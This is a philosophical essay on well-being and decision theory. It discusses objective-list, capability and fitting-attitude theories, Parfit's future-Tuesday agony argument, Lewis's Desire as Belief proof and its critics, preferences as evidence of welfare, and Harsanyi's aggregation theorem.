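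Philosophers also disagree about whether anything can be good without being good for someone. Moore imagined two worlds that nobody would ever see, one beautiful and one a heap of filth, and thought it better for the beautiful one to exist. Welfarists disagree. Bramble's *Welfarism* defines their view as the claim that how well individuals fare fully determines which possible worlds are better. A welfarist can still hold that knowledge benefits people who don't want it. But Susan Wolf doubts that welfarists can explain why great art does so much for us. She argues that if a novel were valuable only for the pleasure or satisfied desire it gives, reading it would add far less to a life than it seems to.

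### Lists, capabilities and fitting preferences

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) used the name "objective list theories" for views that certain things are good or bad for people, whether or not they want the good things or want to avoid the bad ones. His examples of good things included knowledge, developing one's abilities, being a good parent and awareness of true beauty. His examples of bad things included being deceived and taking pleasure in cruelty.

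Critics complain that a list doesn't explain why its items belong on it. Some philosophers in Aristotle's tradition answer that the items all develop capacities central to human nature. Others accept that there is no further explanation, and point out that hedonists can't say why pleasure is good either.

Amartya Sen proposed a different standard, based on what people are able to do and be. He calls the things a person does or is, such as being well nourished or taking part in village life, "functionings", and a person's capability is the set of combinations of functionings open to her. A man who fasts and a man who starves in a famine may be equally undernourished, but only the first could have eaten, so his capability is greater. Martha Nussbaum listed ten central capabilities, including bodily health, affiliation, play and control over one's environment, and argued that every government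 owes its citizens a minimum of each. By her standard, the village women without clean water lacked something important however content they were. She offers the list as a basis for political claims, not as a full account of what makes a life go well.

Sen has declined to fix a list of capabilities, and says the ones that matter are those people have reason to value. Whether his standard is independent of preference therefore depends on where those reasons come from. If people have reason to value only what they would want on reflection, his standard is a version of the corrected-desire theory applied to opportunities.

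Fitting-attitude theories, which A. C. Ewing defended in 1947, stay closer to decision theory. They hold that one thing is better than another if and only if it is fitting to prefer it. If fitting preferences satisfy the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms, they have a utility scale just as actual preferences do. But fittingness is a norm, and people's actual preferences can fail to meet it. The grass-counter prefers his lawn to friendship, but on this theory the lawn is better only if that preference is fitting.

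"Fitting" is hard to define. Suppose a demon will torture everyone who doesn't prefer a saucer of mud to friendship. We then have an excellent reason to prefer the mud, but the threat doesn't make the mud any better. A fitting preference must therefore be one that the object itself merits, and merit is hard to explain without mentioning goodness again. The analysis also doesn't tell us which preferences are fitting. It provides an independent standard only if whether a preference is fitting doesn't depend on somebody's other preferences.

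### Moore's open question

Moore's open question argument, which he used against attempts to define "good", applies directly to anyone who defines it as "preferred" or "desired". It runs as follows:

1. If "good" meant "desired", then to ask whether something desired is good would be like asking whether a bachelor is unmarried.
2. But people who understand both words can seriously wonder whether something they desire is good.
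3. So "good" doesn't mean "desired".
4. If being good and being desired were the same property, the two words would mean the same.
5. So they are different properties.

Moore made the same point about a subtler definition of the good as what we desire to desire. We can desire to desire something and still ask whether it is good.

The fourth step is the doubtful one, because an identity can be true without being obvious from the meanings of the words. People understood the word "water" and could wonder whether water was H₂O before chemists discovered that it is. The philosopher David Copp defends a similar view of ethics, on which an ethical statement and a statement about human welfare might report the same fact, although they express different thoughts.

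Parfit (2017), in *Responses*, answers that two descriptions can necessarily apply to exactly the same things without picking out the same property. The number 2 is both the only even prime and the positive square root of 4, but these are different properties. He adds that if some natural property were the property of being what we ought to do, we would learn from this only that there was no further property to look for, not that the natural property gives an act a different and more important one. Those who believe in such identities don't accept that they need the further property.

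Most desire theorists can accept Moore and Parfit's argument. Heathwood makes the substantive claim that a person's desires make things good for her, not that "good for her" means "desired by her". People can understand that claim and still reject it. The argument is a problem for an economist who thinks that defining welfare as preference satisfaction settles what is good for people. But it doesn't support a list of goods, because one can also understand what knowledge is and wonder whether it is good.

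### Agony on a future Tuesday

Parfit's best-known argument relies on an example rather than on the meaning of words. A man cares about his future pleasures and pains in the usual way, except that he is indifferent to any that will come on a Tuesday. When Tuesday comes, he minds pain as much as anyone. He would choose an agonising operation next Tuesday over a much milder one next Wednesday. He knows that the Tuesday operation will hurt more, that he will be the one in pain, and that Tuesday is only a name in a calendar.

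Parfit imagines a man who prefers an agonising operation on Tuesday to a slightly painful one on Wednesday. The man's preferences can satisfy every axiom of decision theory, and his utility function then gives the agonising operation a higher number. If utilities measured his good, that operation would be better for him. Parfit thinks the preference is irrational because the day of the week is no reason to prefer the worse of two pains.

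A defender of informed desires may reply that nobody who thought clearly would be like this. Parfit answers that this is a guess about psychology, unless the defender's idea of clear thinking already includes a view of what is worth wanting.

In *On What Matters* (2011), Parfit turned the point into a general argument against subjectivism, the view that people's reasons for acting ultimately depend on their desires or similar attitudes. Sobel (2011), in *Parfit's Case against Subjectivism*, discusses it at length. Its steps are roughly these:

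1. Everyone has a reason now to want to avoid future agony.
2. According to subjectivists, a person's present reasons depend on her present desires, or on those she would have after informed and careful deliberation.
3. Someone could deliberate in this way and still have no desire to avoid some future agony.
4. Subjectivism therefore implies that this person may have no reason to avoid it, which is false.

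Sobel accepts the first step but rejects Parfit's restriction to the present. He proposes that if a person will later have a reason to get something, she has a reason now to help bring it about. While he is on the operating table, the Tuesday man will badly want the pain to stop, so he has a reason today to choose Wednesday. Parfit thought subjectivists weren't entitled to such a principle. Sobel replies that it only requires people to take account of whatever they will want. It doesn't specify what is worth wanting, just as transitivity restricts preferences without favouring any particular aim. Sobel would keep the view even if it no longer counted as subjectivism.

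The principle needs limits, though. Someone may know that she will become vicious and want to torture people, but it is hard to believe that this future desire gives her a reason to prepare for the torture now. Sobel calls such cases difficult and sets them aside. Lin (2017), in *Future Desires, the Agony Argument, and Subjectivism about Reasons*, argues that subjectivists can't escape Parfit's argument this way without accepting an otherwise implausible view about which future desires count.

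Sharon Street doubts that we have properly imagined the Tuesday man. Richard Chappell's *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) describes the two versions of him that she considers. In one, his preferences change at midnight, so his Monday self plots against his Tuesday self, almost as if a different person took over his body once a week. In the other, he remains indifferent throughout Tuesday. He might then hardly suffer from his pain, observing it as calmly as a monk walking on hot coals.

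Chappell changes the case so that the man will not be calm while he suffers. The man must choose between moderate suffering on Wednesday and intense suffering on Tuesday, during which he will believe that it is Wednesday. If he chooses Wednesday, he does care about suffering on Tuesdays after all. If he chooses Tuesday, he will suffer terribly, and his preference looks as irrational as before. Street could still say that he would be very strange but not mistaken, provided that none of his values counted against his choice. The disagreement is then about whether Parfit's first premise is true of every possible person.

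Even if Parfit wins this argument, his example gives only limited support to an independent standard, because in his view the badness of agony still depends on an attitude of the person who has it. He holds that it is bad to have a sensation one dislikes, but that the sensation is not bad in itself. Nobody needs a reason to dislike a sensation. Some people love cold showers and others hate them, and neither group is wrong.

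Parfit denies that this dislike is a desire, because one can want a future pain not to happen but can dislike only a sensation one is having now. Sobel replies that disliking may still be a special kind of desire, directed at how a present experience feels. If Sobel is right, the Tuesday man's mistake is to ignore what he will want later. Heathwood's desire theory implies that the Tuesday operation is worse for him, because the theory counts the desires he will have on the day. The example refutes the claim that a person's present ranking determines her good, but her good may still depend on her desires in some other way.

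In *Subjective Prohibitions* (2010), Chappell suggests that Parfit could defend a weaker claim. If he insists that everyone has a reason to avoid agony, he must argue against nihilists, who think nobody has reasons for anything, as well as subjectivists. He could instead dispute the reasons that subjectivists say people have. If Bob wants above all to torture a puppy, and would still want to when fully informed, subjectivism seems to imply that he ought to do it, which nihilists can also reject.

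### Food and the monument

Suppose a man would go without a decent diet to build a monument to his god. T. M. Scanlon argues in *Preference and urgency* (1975) that the man's claim on others for help with the monument needn't be as strong as his claim to enough food. But if the strength of a claim depended on how much the claimant wanted the thing, his claim to the monument would be stronger, because he would give up the food for it. Scanlon concludes that we seem to compare people's claims by an objective standard, meaning one not based solely on the preferences of those affected.

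The man already took into account that hunger would frustrate many of his other desires when he ranked the monument above food, so appealing to those desires doesn't help. Harsanyi might exclude the preference for the monument because it isn't about the man's own life. But if the man wanted to make a dangerous solo voyage instead, most people would still help him to eat before they helped him to sail.

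The argument concerns what people can claim from others, which may differ from what benefits them. The monument might make the man's life go better than food would, but others may fairly decline to pay for an unusual and expensive ambition that he could have done without. They might also worry that people would cultivate strong wants if those wants earned them more help. These are reasons not to distribute aid according to preferences, even if preferences determine what is good for each person.

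Scanlon found the case for an objective standard inconclusive and possibly circular. We may regard food as urgent because it is objectively important to a life, or we may call it important because people with very different aims need a shared basis for settling their claims and can agree on food. On the second explanation, which Scanlon took seriously, the standard is independent of the claimant's own preferences but still depends on what people with different preferences could accept.

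### Goods that leave a person cold

Railton thought that a person's good must be able to appeal to her, and this counts against any list of goods that leaves out her attitudes. A woman might spend years mastering organic chemistry because her parents insist, yet never enjoy it, and not come to care about it however much she reflected. If knowledge is good for people whether or not they want it, her knowledge of chemistry is good for her. Railton would call that an intolerably alienated conception of her good, and Connie Rosati has argued that nothing can be good for a person unless she is capable of caring about it.

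Some items on the usual lists avoid the objection. Nobody can have a friend without caring about him, so nobody is completely indifferent to their own friendships. For knowledge and achievement, one answer is that a fully rational woman would care about chemistry. But defenders of any theory can claim that rational people would be moved by whatever it recommends, and Hubin (1999), in *What's Special about Humeanism*, calls this "an empty boast". This answer connects the woman's good to an ideal of rationality rather than to anything in her.

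Parfit suggested a better answer at the end of his discussion of well-being. Perhaps people benefit from engaging in worthwhile activities that they want to be engaged in. On this hybrid view, the reluctant chemist gains little from her knowledge and the grass-counter gains little from his enthusiasm, because each meets only one of the two conditions. But the standard still depends partly on preference, since nothing benefits a person who doesn't want it.

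That last implication isn't obviously right. Someone in a deep depression may want nothing at all, yet her friends still think some things would be good for her. A hybrid theorist can say that recovery would be good for her because she would then want and enjoy things. Those who rely on a list can say more simply that she is already worse off for having lost touch with her friends. Rosati could reply that the depressed person is still capable of caring about her friends. The case of the woman and chemistry is different, because by hypothesis nothing in her would ever respond to it.

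### Strange properties and how to detect them

In *Ethics* (1977), J. L. Mackie argued that objective values would be unlike anything else in the universe. They would be features of the world, and anyone who recognised them would thereby know what to pursue, whatever that person wanted. He thought people would also need a special faculty to perceive them, and that nothing we know about perception or science suggests we have one. He concluded that there are no such values and that ordinary moral judgements are false.

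Parfit denies that the truths he believes in involve a strange realm of objects. In *Responses* he compares them to mathematical truths. No one doubts arithmetic just because scientists haven't found any numbers, and no one can explain in simpler terms why two and two couldn't make five. If "agony is bad" is true in the same way, nothing has to exist in a hidden place to make it true.

Mackie asked what kind of thing a value is and how we could know about it. The comparison with mathematics helps more with the first question than the second. Mathematicians can usually settle disagreements by proof, but people who disagree about whether beauty matters for its own sake have no similar method. Street adds a problem about the origin of our beliefs. Natural selection favoured ancestors who cared about survival and children, whether or not these were objectively valuable. If our values match an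 independent standard, they do so either by luck or because some process helped our ancestors detect it, and she thinks biology does not support the second explanation. Defenders of such a standard reply that evolution also gave people the ability to reason, which they have used to learn things far beyond what helped their ancestors survive, such as higher mathematics.

These worries do little to support the desire theorist. She holds that fulfilling people's desires is good for them, whether or not they desire that it be so. As Sobel says, the principle that people's concerns give them reasons can't itself be assessed by anyone's concerns. If Mackie's argument refutes the claim that knowledge is good, it seems also to refute the claim that getting what one wants is good. The desire theorist does, however, avoid having to find out which of the many things people want are worth wanting.

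### Opportunity instead of welfare

Those who have tried to find out what is good for people have produced different lists. The legal philosopher John Finnis includes religion, which Nussbaum doesn't count as a separate item, and she includes living in relation to other species, which he leaves out. An official with a list of goods may also be tempted to give people what is on it instead of what they ask for. A list theorist can include autonomy and add that even if something is good for a person, nobody is thereby entitled to force it on her. But the official must still decide how much her autonomy is worth compared with her health.

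The economist Robert Sugden thinks we shouldn't judge institutions by welfare at all. He addresses his recommendations to individuals who might agree on rules for living together, rather than to an official who maximises society's good. He argues that each individual has an interest in being able to get whatever she might want and is willing to pay for. Institutions meet his opportunity criterion if people are free to make any feasible exchange that everyone involved might want to make. Sugden proved that competitive markets satisfy such a criterion even if people's preferences are incoherent. The student who gives two different prices for the same mug can keep it or sell it, and nobody has to work out which price reflects her true preference.

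Sugden objects to Sen's standard for similar reasons. If only the opportunities that people have reason to value count, someone must decide which those are, and may overrule the people themselves. But people may not always want more opportunities. Someone trying to stop gambling may be glad that the casino has closed. Sugden answers that a responsible person accepts all her choices as her own, including those she later regrets, and wouldn't ask for rules that protect her from herself. But many people who have themselves banned from casinos seem to want such rules.

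The criterion also doesn't help the official who has enough of a drug for only one of two patients and has to compare what it would do for each. Sugden has given a good reason not to base the rules of a market on a theory of the good, but other decisions require such a theory.

### Goods without a common measure

Even if an independent standard exists and everyone agrees on the list of goods, decision theorists would still need a complete ranking to turn that standard into a utility function, and lives that contain different goods may be very hard to rank. Suppose that neither career would be better for the woman who gave up law for teaching. The two careers need not be equally good. If they were, a slightly better teaching job would be better for her than law. So if a small improvement to the teaching job wouldn't make it better than law, the careers were not equally good to begin with.

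Parfit calls such options imprecisely equal. He points out that "at least as good as" is transitive but "not worse than" isn't. The original teaching job is not worse than law, and law is not worse than the better teaching job, but the original job is worse than the better one. No utility function can represent this, because any two numbers are either equal or one is larger than the other.

One can describe the careers with a range of weights instead. Suppose the list contains only friendship and achievement, and friendship can acceptably get any weight from 40% to 60%, with the rest going to achievement.

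| | Friendship | Achievement | Total at 40% | Total at 60% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Law | 5 | 8 | 6.8 | 6.2 |
| Teaching | 8 | 5 | 6.2 | 6.8 |
| Better teaching job | 8 | 5.2 | 6.32 | 6.88 |

The improved teaching job ranks above the original one at every acceptable weight, so it is better. Neither teaching job is better or worse than law, because the order depends on the weight. Sen recommends such partial rankings and thinks they often settle urgent questions. For example, a famine reduces almost everything that anyone would put on a list of good things.

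Lists that rank one good above any amount of another raise a different problem. W. D. Ross, for example, thought that no amount of pleasure could equal any amount of virtue. On such a list, a life with virtue and pleasure is better than a life with virtue alone, which is better than a life with pleasure alone. Continuity requires that some gamble between the first and the last be better than the certainty of virtue alone. But if no gain in pleasure is worth even the smallest risk to virtue, no such gamble exists. The ranking may then be complete and still have no von Neumann-Morgenstern utility function. A list theorist can avoid this by allowing very small risks to virtue for the sake of pleasure, just as people who value their lives above any pleasure still accept a small risk of death when they drive to a party.

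People's preferences have gaps too, but a person can fill them by making up her mind. When the lawyer decides to teach, she comes to prefer teaching, but her decision doesn't make it the better career by an independent standard. On Rabinowicz's fitting-attitudes account, when two options are on a par, it is permissible to prefer either. The lawyer's utility function will then rank teaching above law, although the standard also allows her to prefer law.

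### Values that come from valuing

Constructivists look for a standard that can correct people's preferences but does not exist independently of the people who value things. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics*, they hold that there are normative truths, and that these are true because of what agents would agree to under specified conditions. Schwartz and Velasco (2019) say the basic idea is that our practical commitments as agents make normative claims true. They note that some philosophers regard constructivism as a form of realism, while others contrast the two.

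Christine Korsgaard thinks that the commitments everyone has are enough to yield a morality. Her argument in *The Sources of Normativity* (1996) begins with the fact that people can step back from an impulse and ask whether it gives them a reason. To answer, they rely on some conception of who they are, such as a mother or a teacher. A teacher could give up teaching, but she couldn't give up every such conception and still have reasons to act. Korsgaard infers that she must value herself as a being who needs reasons, and that if she values this humanity in herself, she must value it in others as well. On this view, Bob's desire to torture a puppy doesn't settle what he has reason to do, because he has other commitments simply as someone who acts for reasons. (Korsgaard extends a version of the argument to animals.)

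Both inferences are open to doubt. A collector may value stamps only because he is a collector, without thinking that collectors are valuable. And a selfish man who values his own humanity may say that it matters to him because it is his.

Street is a constructivist who thinks that no such argument can succeed. As the philosopher Kenneth Walden explains, she denies that simply being someone who makes normative judgements commits anyone to particular moral conclusions. On Street's view, a person's reasons follow from her own values and the facts. She can be wrong about her reasons if she overlooks a fact or fails to notice what her values imply. For instance, nobody can really judge that she must get to Rome while denying that she has any reason to take the only means of getting there. But Street accepts that if the emperor Caligula valued torture above everything else, and all his values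 were consistent with one another, he would have reason to torture people.

Street's standard isn't independent in the sense defined here. It can overrule a person's current preference, but only by appealing to other things she values. It therefore belongs with the corrected-desire theories, although it starts from judgements about reasons instead of desires. Korsgaard's standard is harder to classify. If her argument works, cruelty is wrong even for someone whose preferences all favour it, and no change in anyone's preferences would alter that. To this extent her standard is independent. But its authority comes from what valuing anything involves, so it would have no authority over a being that pursued goals without ever asking whether it had reason to.

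## How utilities would relate to judgements about what is good

Suppose there is an independent standard of good and people can form beliefs about it. A person's utilities might then reflect what she thinks is good, even though they don't make anything good. The lawyer who took up teaching wanted to teach because she judged it a better way to spend a life. If rational people always want things because they judge them better, the strength of their desires might match their judgements of value, and we could infer one from the other.

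### Desire as belief

In *Desire as Belief*, David Lewis (1988) imagines that you are in a philosophy department choosing between two job candidates. Neiss is your old friend, affable and fair-minded. Meane is the opposite but slightly better at philosophy, and you reluctantly vote for Meane because you believe that doing so would be good, all things considered. This looks like a counterexample to Hume's view that only desires move us and beliefs just guide us to what we want. Lewis replies that some desires are warm and others cold, and that you had a cold desire to hire the best candidate even though you felt no enthusiasm for Meane.

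Lewis then tested a precise version of his opponents' view, which he called Desire as Belief. It holds that a rational person desires something exactly as strongly as she believes it to be good:

Des(A) = P(A is good).

Here A is anything that might be true, such as that the department hires Meane, and Des is Jeffrey's desirability, measured on a scale from 0 to 1. Lewis's proof that this can't be right has two further assumptions. One is the standard rule for learning, on which a person who learns E gives every claim the probability it previously had given E. The other, now called Invariance, is that learning that A is true doesn't change how desirable A is. The simplest version of the proof, from a second paper in 1996, runs as follows:

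1. Before she learns whether A is true, Des(A) = P(A is good).
2. The thesis must still hold after she learns A. By the rule for learning, her desire for A then equals P(A is good, given A).
3. By Invariance, her desire for A is the same before and after.
4. So P(A is good) = P(A is good, given A), which means that A and "A is good" are probabilistically independent.
5. This must be true of every rational state of belief, including any she reaches by learning something else. But some things she could learn would destroy the independence.

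Suppose you think there is a 50% chance that the department has hired Meane and a 50% chance that hiring Meane is good, and you treat the two claims as independent. A colleague who knows the truth about both tells you only that at least one is true.

| | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hired, and hiring Meane is good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Hired, and hiring Meane isn't good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Not hired, and hiring Meane is good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
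| Not hired, and hiring Meane isn't good | 1/4 | 0 |
| Probability that hiring Meane is good | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| The same, given that the department hired Meane | 1/2 | 1/2 |

According to Desire as Belief, your desire for the department to hire Meane should now be 2/3. If you then learn that it did, the probability that hiring Meane is good falls to 1/2, so your desire must also fall to 1/2, contrary to Invariance.

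Hájek and Pettit (2004), in *Desire Beyond Belief*, point out that claiming only that desire and belief are nearly equal doesn't help, because the gap can be large. If both probabilities had started at 0.01, your colleague's remark would have raised the probability that hiring Meane is good to about 0.5, while the probability that it is good given that the department hired Meane would have stayed at 0.01.

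### Whether learning can change a desire

Much of the later debate is about Invariance. In *Desire-as-belief revisited*, Bradley and List (2009) identify three claims that can't all be true: that desire always equals belief in desirability (Desire as Belief), that learning A never changes the desire for A (Invariance), and that A is sometimes correlated with A's being desirable. They see no reason for anyone to hold all three. They describe a model that separates factual claims from evaluative ones, in which learning facts never changes a person's beliefs about value. Desire as Belief and Invariance are both true in this model, at least for the purely factual claims it covers. Your colleague's remark mixes fact and value, so the model doesn't cover it.

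Bradley and List find Invariance implausible where there is a correlation. If you trust the hiring committee, learning that it chose Meane gives you evidence that Meane was a good choice, so you may well think better of the appointment.

Lewis argued for Invariance, though. The desirability of A is an average over the possible worlds in which A is true, and a complete description of a world includes what is good in it. He imagined a world where pain is the only good and everyone is about to be in excruciating pain forever. He had to value that world highly, since by stipulation pain is good there. His conviction that pain isn't good only made him think such a world very improbable. So learning something may change the probability of a world but not its value.

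Bradley and List reply that people may also care which evaluative standard is the true one. Someone who high-jumps well but sprints poorly may hope that athletic ability depends mostly on jumping. If she learns that she will sprint well, she may hope instead that it depends mostly on sprinting. But Lewis could answer that a complete description of a world already includes how fast she runs in it.

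Bradley and Stefánsson (2016), in *Desire, Expectation, and Invariance*, make a more basic objection, that Invariance contradicts the decision theory Lewis was using. On the usual interpretation, Jeffrey's desirability measures how welcome a piece of news would be. For any claim B,

Des(B or not B) = Des(B) × P(B) + Des(not B) × P(not B).

"B or not B" is never news, so Jeffrey gave it a constant, neutral desirability. This desirability is the average of the desirabilities of B and not B, weighted by their probabilities, so if someone becomes certain of B, B becomes neutral too. For example, you aren't excited to hear that you will survive the day if you were already sure of it, though you would be devastated to hear that you won't.

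This is correct for news, but it depends on a convention about the zero point. Bradley and Stefánsson keep "B or not B" at zero and let the desirability of each possible world change as beliefs change. We could instead keep each world's desirability fixed, as Lewis did. Invariance then follows from the averaging formula, because learning A doesn't change the relative probabilities of the different ways for A to be true. Both conventions rank the worlds in the same order. Desire as Belief is a strange thesis partly because it equates a number whose zero and unit are conventional with a probability, whose zero and unit are not.

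### Confidence and amounts of good

Bradley and Stefánsson also have an objection that doesn't depend on Invariance. In their example, you are out sailing when your friends Ann and Bob fall overboard. You are almost certain, say 95%, that it would be good to save Ann. You find it about twice as desirable to save both as to save only Ann, so you would be indifferent between saving Ann for certain and an even chance of saving both or neither. According to Desire as Belief, you must then give a probability of 1.9 to the claim that it would be good to save both, but no probability can be higher than 1.

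I find this more persuasive than Lewis's proof, because it explains what is wrong with the thesis. How confident someone is that a thing is good differs from how good she thinks it is. People can be certain that a biscuit would be good and still not want it very much.

The objection also rules out one reply to Lewis's proof. Byrne and Hájek (1997), in *David Hume, David Lewis and decision theory*, suggested that Lewis's opponents could adopt causal decision theory, which weighs outcomes by how likely an act is to cause them, instead of by how likely they are given that the person performs the act. But a causal decision theorist should also think that saving two friends is about twice as good as saving one.

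Broome (1991), in *Desire, belief and expectation*, proposed a better thesis, that a rational person desires something to a degree equal to its expected goodness. If Gᵢ is the claim that the world is good to degree i, then

Des(A) = the sum, over all degrees i, of i × P(Gᵢ, given A).

Suppose the lawyer thinks that if she teaches, there is a 0.7 chance that things will be good to degree 10 and a 0.3 chance that they will be good to degree 4. She should then desire to teach to degree 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 4 = 8.2. In the sailing case, you can be almost certain that saving Ann alone is good to degree 1 and that saving both is good to degree 2, so saving both can be twice as desirable.

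The formula also avoids Lewis's conclusion about independence, because it uses probabilities given A from the start. If there are only two degrees, 0 and 1, and the outcome of hiring Meane is good exactly when hiring Meane is good, your desire for the department to hire Meane starts at 1/2 and stays there after your colleague's remark and after the news that Meane got the job.

Broome thinks that Hume's followers and their opponents can both accept this thesis, since they disagree only about whether people's desires ultimately determine how good a world is. Bradley and Stefánsson show that the thesis follows from Jeffrey's formula if we sort worlds into groups Gᵢ, where every world in Gᵢ has desirability i. The formula makes Des(A) an average of the values Des(A and Gᵢ), weighted by P(Gᵢ, given A), and each Des(A and Gᵢ) equals i.

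But the derivation works only if a world's degree of goodness is the same number as its desirability to the person. If "good to degree i" means "desirable to her to degree i", this is true by definition, and the man who counts grass satisfies the thesis as well as anyone. If goodness is an independent standard, the thesis requires her to value each completely described world exactly as much as it is good. None of the axioms requires this substantive norm about what to want, and most Humeans in Broome's earlier sense, who think that no preference is irrational on its own, would reject it.

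The thesis also has a technical difficulty. If desirability is news value, a person's desire for A becomes neutral once she learns A, but the right-hand side of Broome's formula doesn't seem to change. Bradley and Stefánsson conclude that which worlds count as "good to degree i" must change as she learns. Hájek and Pettit had already defended Desire as Belief in a similar way, by letting the content of "A is good" depend on the person's state of mind. Lewis thought this defence too easy, because one can find a claim with a matching probability for almost any desire, but that doesn't make it the claim that A is objectively good. Hájek and Pettit answer that on some ethical theories what is good or right does depend on the agent.

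Someone who believes in an independent standard of goodness should side with Lewis, unless learning changes only the numbers assigned to worlds. Bradley and Stefánsson say that learning can move the zero point while the ranking of worlds by goodness stays fixed, which such a person can accept.

Other results may still threaten the repair. Nissan-Rozen (2015), in *A triviality result for the "desire by necessity" thesis*, proves that Broome's thesis and three other reasonable conditions can hold together only in trivial cases. Russell and Hawthorne (2015), in *General Dynamic Triviality Theorems*, look at weaker principles, such as the principle that, conditional on A's being better than B, one ought to desire A more than B.

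Lewis's proof therefore shows less than it first seems to. It never uses the meaning of "good". Bradley and Stefánsson point out that the same argument works if we replace "A is good" with "A will satisfy my considered desires", so it is no more of a problem for realists about value than for many subjectivists, though Graham Oddie, who thought the proof unsound, wrote that if it were sound it would come as close as any argument could to refuting realism. The proof also doesn't show that judgements of value never motivate people. Your belief that Meane was the better choice may have caused your vote, with or without a cold desire. At most, the proof shows that a rational person's degree of desire can't always equal her degree of belief in a fixed claim about goodness.

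### Preferences as evidence

If people did want things in proportion to their expected goodness, their preferences would be a guide to their beliefs about what is good. If those beliefs were also reliable, their preferences would be evidence of what is good. Hausman and McPherson (2009), in *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare Economics*, defend welfare economics on a more modest version of this idea. They accept the usual objections to equating well-being with getting what one prefers, but preferences can still be evidence of what is good for people.

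The difference matters when there is other evidence. Suppose a patient prefers treatment X to treatment Y, and people in her position prefer the treatment that is better for them 80% of the time. If her doctor had no idea which was better, the doctor should now be 80% confident in X. But if the doctor was already 90% confident in Y, the odds against X were 9 to 1. The patient's preference is four times as likely if X is better, so the odds fall to 9 to 4, and the doctor should still be about 69% confident that Y is better for her. If well-being consisted in satisfying actual preferences, her preference would have settled the question. (She may have the right to choose X in any case.)

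In *Can an evidential account justify relying on preferences for well-being policy?*, Hersch sets out three conditions under which choices are evidence of well-being on this view. People must have true beliefs about their options, be competent judges of what is good for them, and aim at their own good when they choose. Each condition can fail while the others hold. Someone may drink from a glass without knowing that it contains arsenic. Someone in very low spirits may know what is in the glass but wrongly judge that death would be good for her. A third person may know that the drink will kill her and that dying would be bad for her, but drink it because nothing else will convince the authorities that a water supply used by millions is poisoned.

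It is hard to say how often all three conditions hold, because we can't count people's mistakes about their own good without an independent way to tell what is good for them. The conditions probably hold for much everyday shopping. A woman who buys the same coffee every morning knows how it tastes, has had many chances to change her mind, and is usually buying it for herself. The conditions are much less likely to hold for the operation, since she will have it only once and has to rely on her surgeon for the odds. They fail for many people who would pay to save a forest they will never visit. Even simple experiences can mislead people, as when most of the students who held their hands in cold water chose to repeat the trial that contained more pain.

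Hausman's solution is to rely on platitudes, such as that enjoyment makes a life better and illness makes it worse. Economists can use these to recognise when people judge well, and they don't have to settle on a theory of well-being first. This seems reasonable, but it means economists need some knowledge of what is good before they can treat anyone's preferences as evidence of it.

Hersch argues that the platitudes don't favour preferences over other evidence. We hardly need to ask what people choose when a platitude applies. Where none does, as in deciding whether school uniforms should be cotton or polyester, we have to assume that people judge as well as they do in the clear cases. But we could defend surveys of life satisfaction or figures for life expectancy in the same way. If people would pay more for one policy but report greater satisfaction under another, the evidential view doesn't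 determine which measure to trust.

This is a serious gap in a defence of the way economists favour choices over other data, but it isn't an objection to treating preferences as evidence. Doctors also use several imperfect tests, and when the results conflict, they look for reasons to think one test went wrong. In *Why Satisfy Preferences?* (2012), Hausman draws the natural conclusion that where preferences aren't good evidence of benefit, there is little reason to satisfy them. Those who think people are entitled to run their own lives will want to qualify this, because a person may be entitled to make a choice that isn't evidence of her good.

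### Utility as a description of betterness

On the evidential view, the woman's utility function still represents her preferences, and her good is a separate thing that the function may or may not match. Broome's *Weighing goods* instead applies the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms to betterness. The chapter *The Coherence of Good* (1991) argues that betterness for each person and betterness overall both satisfy the axioms.

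The proof holds whether "A ranks above B" means that someone prefers A or that A is better for her. So 20 more years could have a utility of 0.6 on the scale of the woman's good and 0.7 on the scale of her preferences.

Such a scale is useful for checking whether judgements about her good are consistent. Suppose her doctor accepts that 20 years has a utility of 0.6, but thinks an even chance of 20 or 40 years is worse for her than a 0.75 chance of 40. The even chance has an expected utility of 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.8, compared with 0.75 for the other option, so the doctor has to revise one of these judgements or reject an axiom.

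We have some reason to accept the axioms for betterness. Comparatives such as "taller than" and "heavier than" are transitive, and it is natural to think that "better than" is too. Facts about what is good for the woman can also settle when two outcomes are the same, which the axioms couldn't do for preferences. If 20 years are worse for her when she gets them by losing a gamble for 40, they are a different outcome from 20 certain years. If they are no worse, her betterness scale must give them the same number. This would be circular if her preferences determined what is good for her, but here they don't. The other axioms remain doubtful in cases already described, such as two careers that nobody can rank precisely, or virtue that no amount of pleasure could outweigh.

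However, this approach gives up the claim that the numbers come from choice. An observer could in principle find the woman's 0.7 by offering her gambles until she was indifferent. No such procedure exists for the 0.6, which depends on someone's judgement of what is good for her. If a second doctor thinks that 20 years are as good for her as a 0.8 chance of 40, both doctors can satisfy every axiom, and decision theory cannot show which of them is right.

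Broome thinks betterness is usually more fundamental than value, and that intuitions about how much value something has may have no clear meaning until we connect them to judgements about what is better than what. A utility function for betterness describes the structure of those judgements, such as how the goodness of a gamble depends on the goodness of its outcomes. The content of the judgements has to come from somewhere else, perhaps from a theory of well-being or from evidence about the person.

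That evidence can include her choices. The doctors might start from the woman's own 0.7 and ask whether she understood the odds, and how much her dread of operating theatres affected her answer. If they decide that an hour of fear hardly matters next to 20 years of life, they may lower the number to 0.6. They would still be using her preferences as evidence, but giving her fear so little weight would be a judgement about her good that they didn't get from her choices.

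## Adding up the utilities of different people

Even if both doctors agreed on a number for the woman, an official with enough of a drug for only one of two patients would still have to weigh her gain against someone else's. The strongest attempt to answer such questions with utilities is a theorem that Harsanyi published in 1955. It derives a sum of utilities from premises that concern how prospects rank and don't involve adding.

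### Three premises and a proof

The premises are:

- For each person, the ranking of prospects satisfies the von Neumann-Morgenstern (VNM) axioms.
- The overall ranking, which takes everyone into account, satisfies the same axioms.
- If one prospect is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall, and if it is also better for someone, it is better overall.

Economists call the last premise ex ante Pareto, where "ex ante" means before anyone knows how things will turn out. Harsanyi stated his premises in terms of preferences, while Gustafsson and Kowalczyk state them in terms of betterness. Either way, the theorem implies that each person can be given a positive weight so that the overall ranking orders prospects by the weighted sum of everyone's expected utilities.

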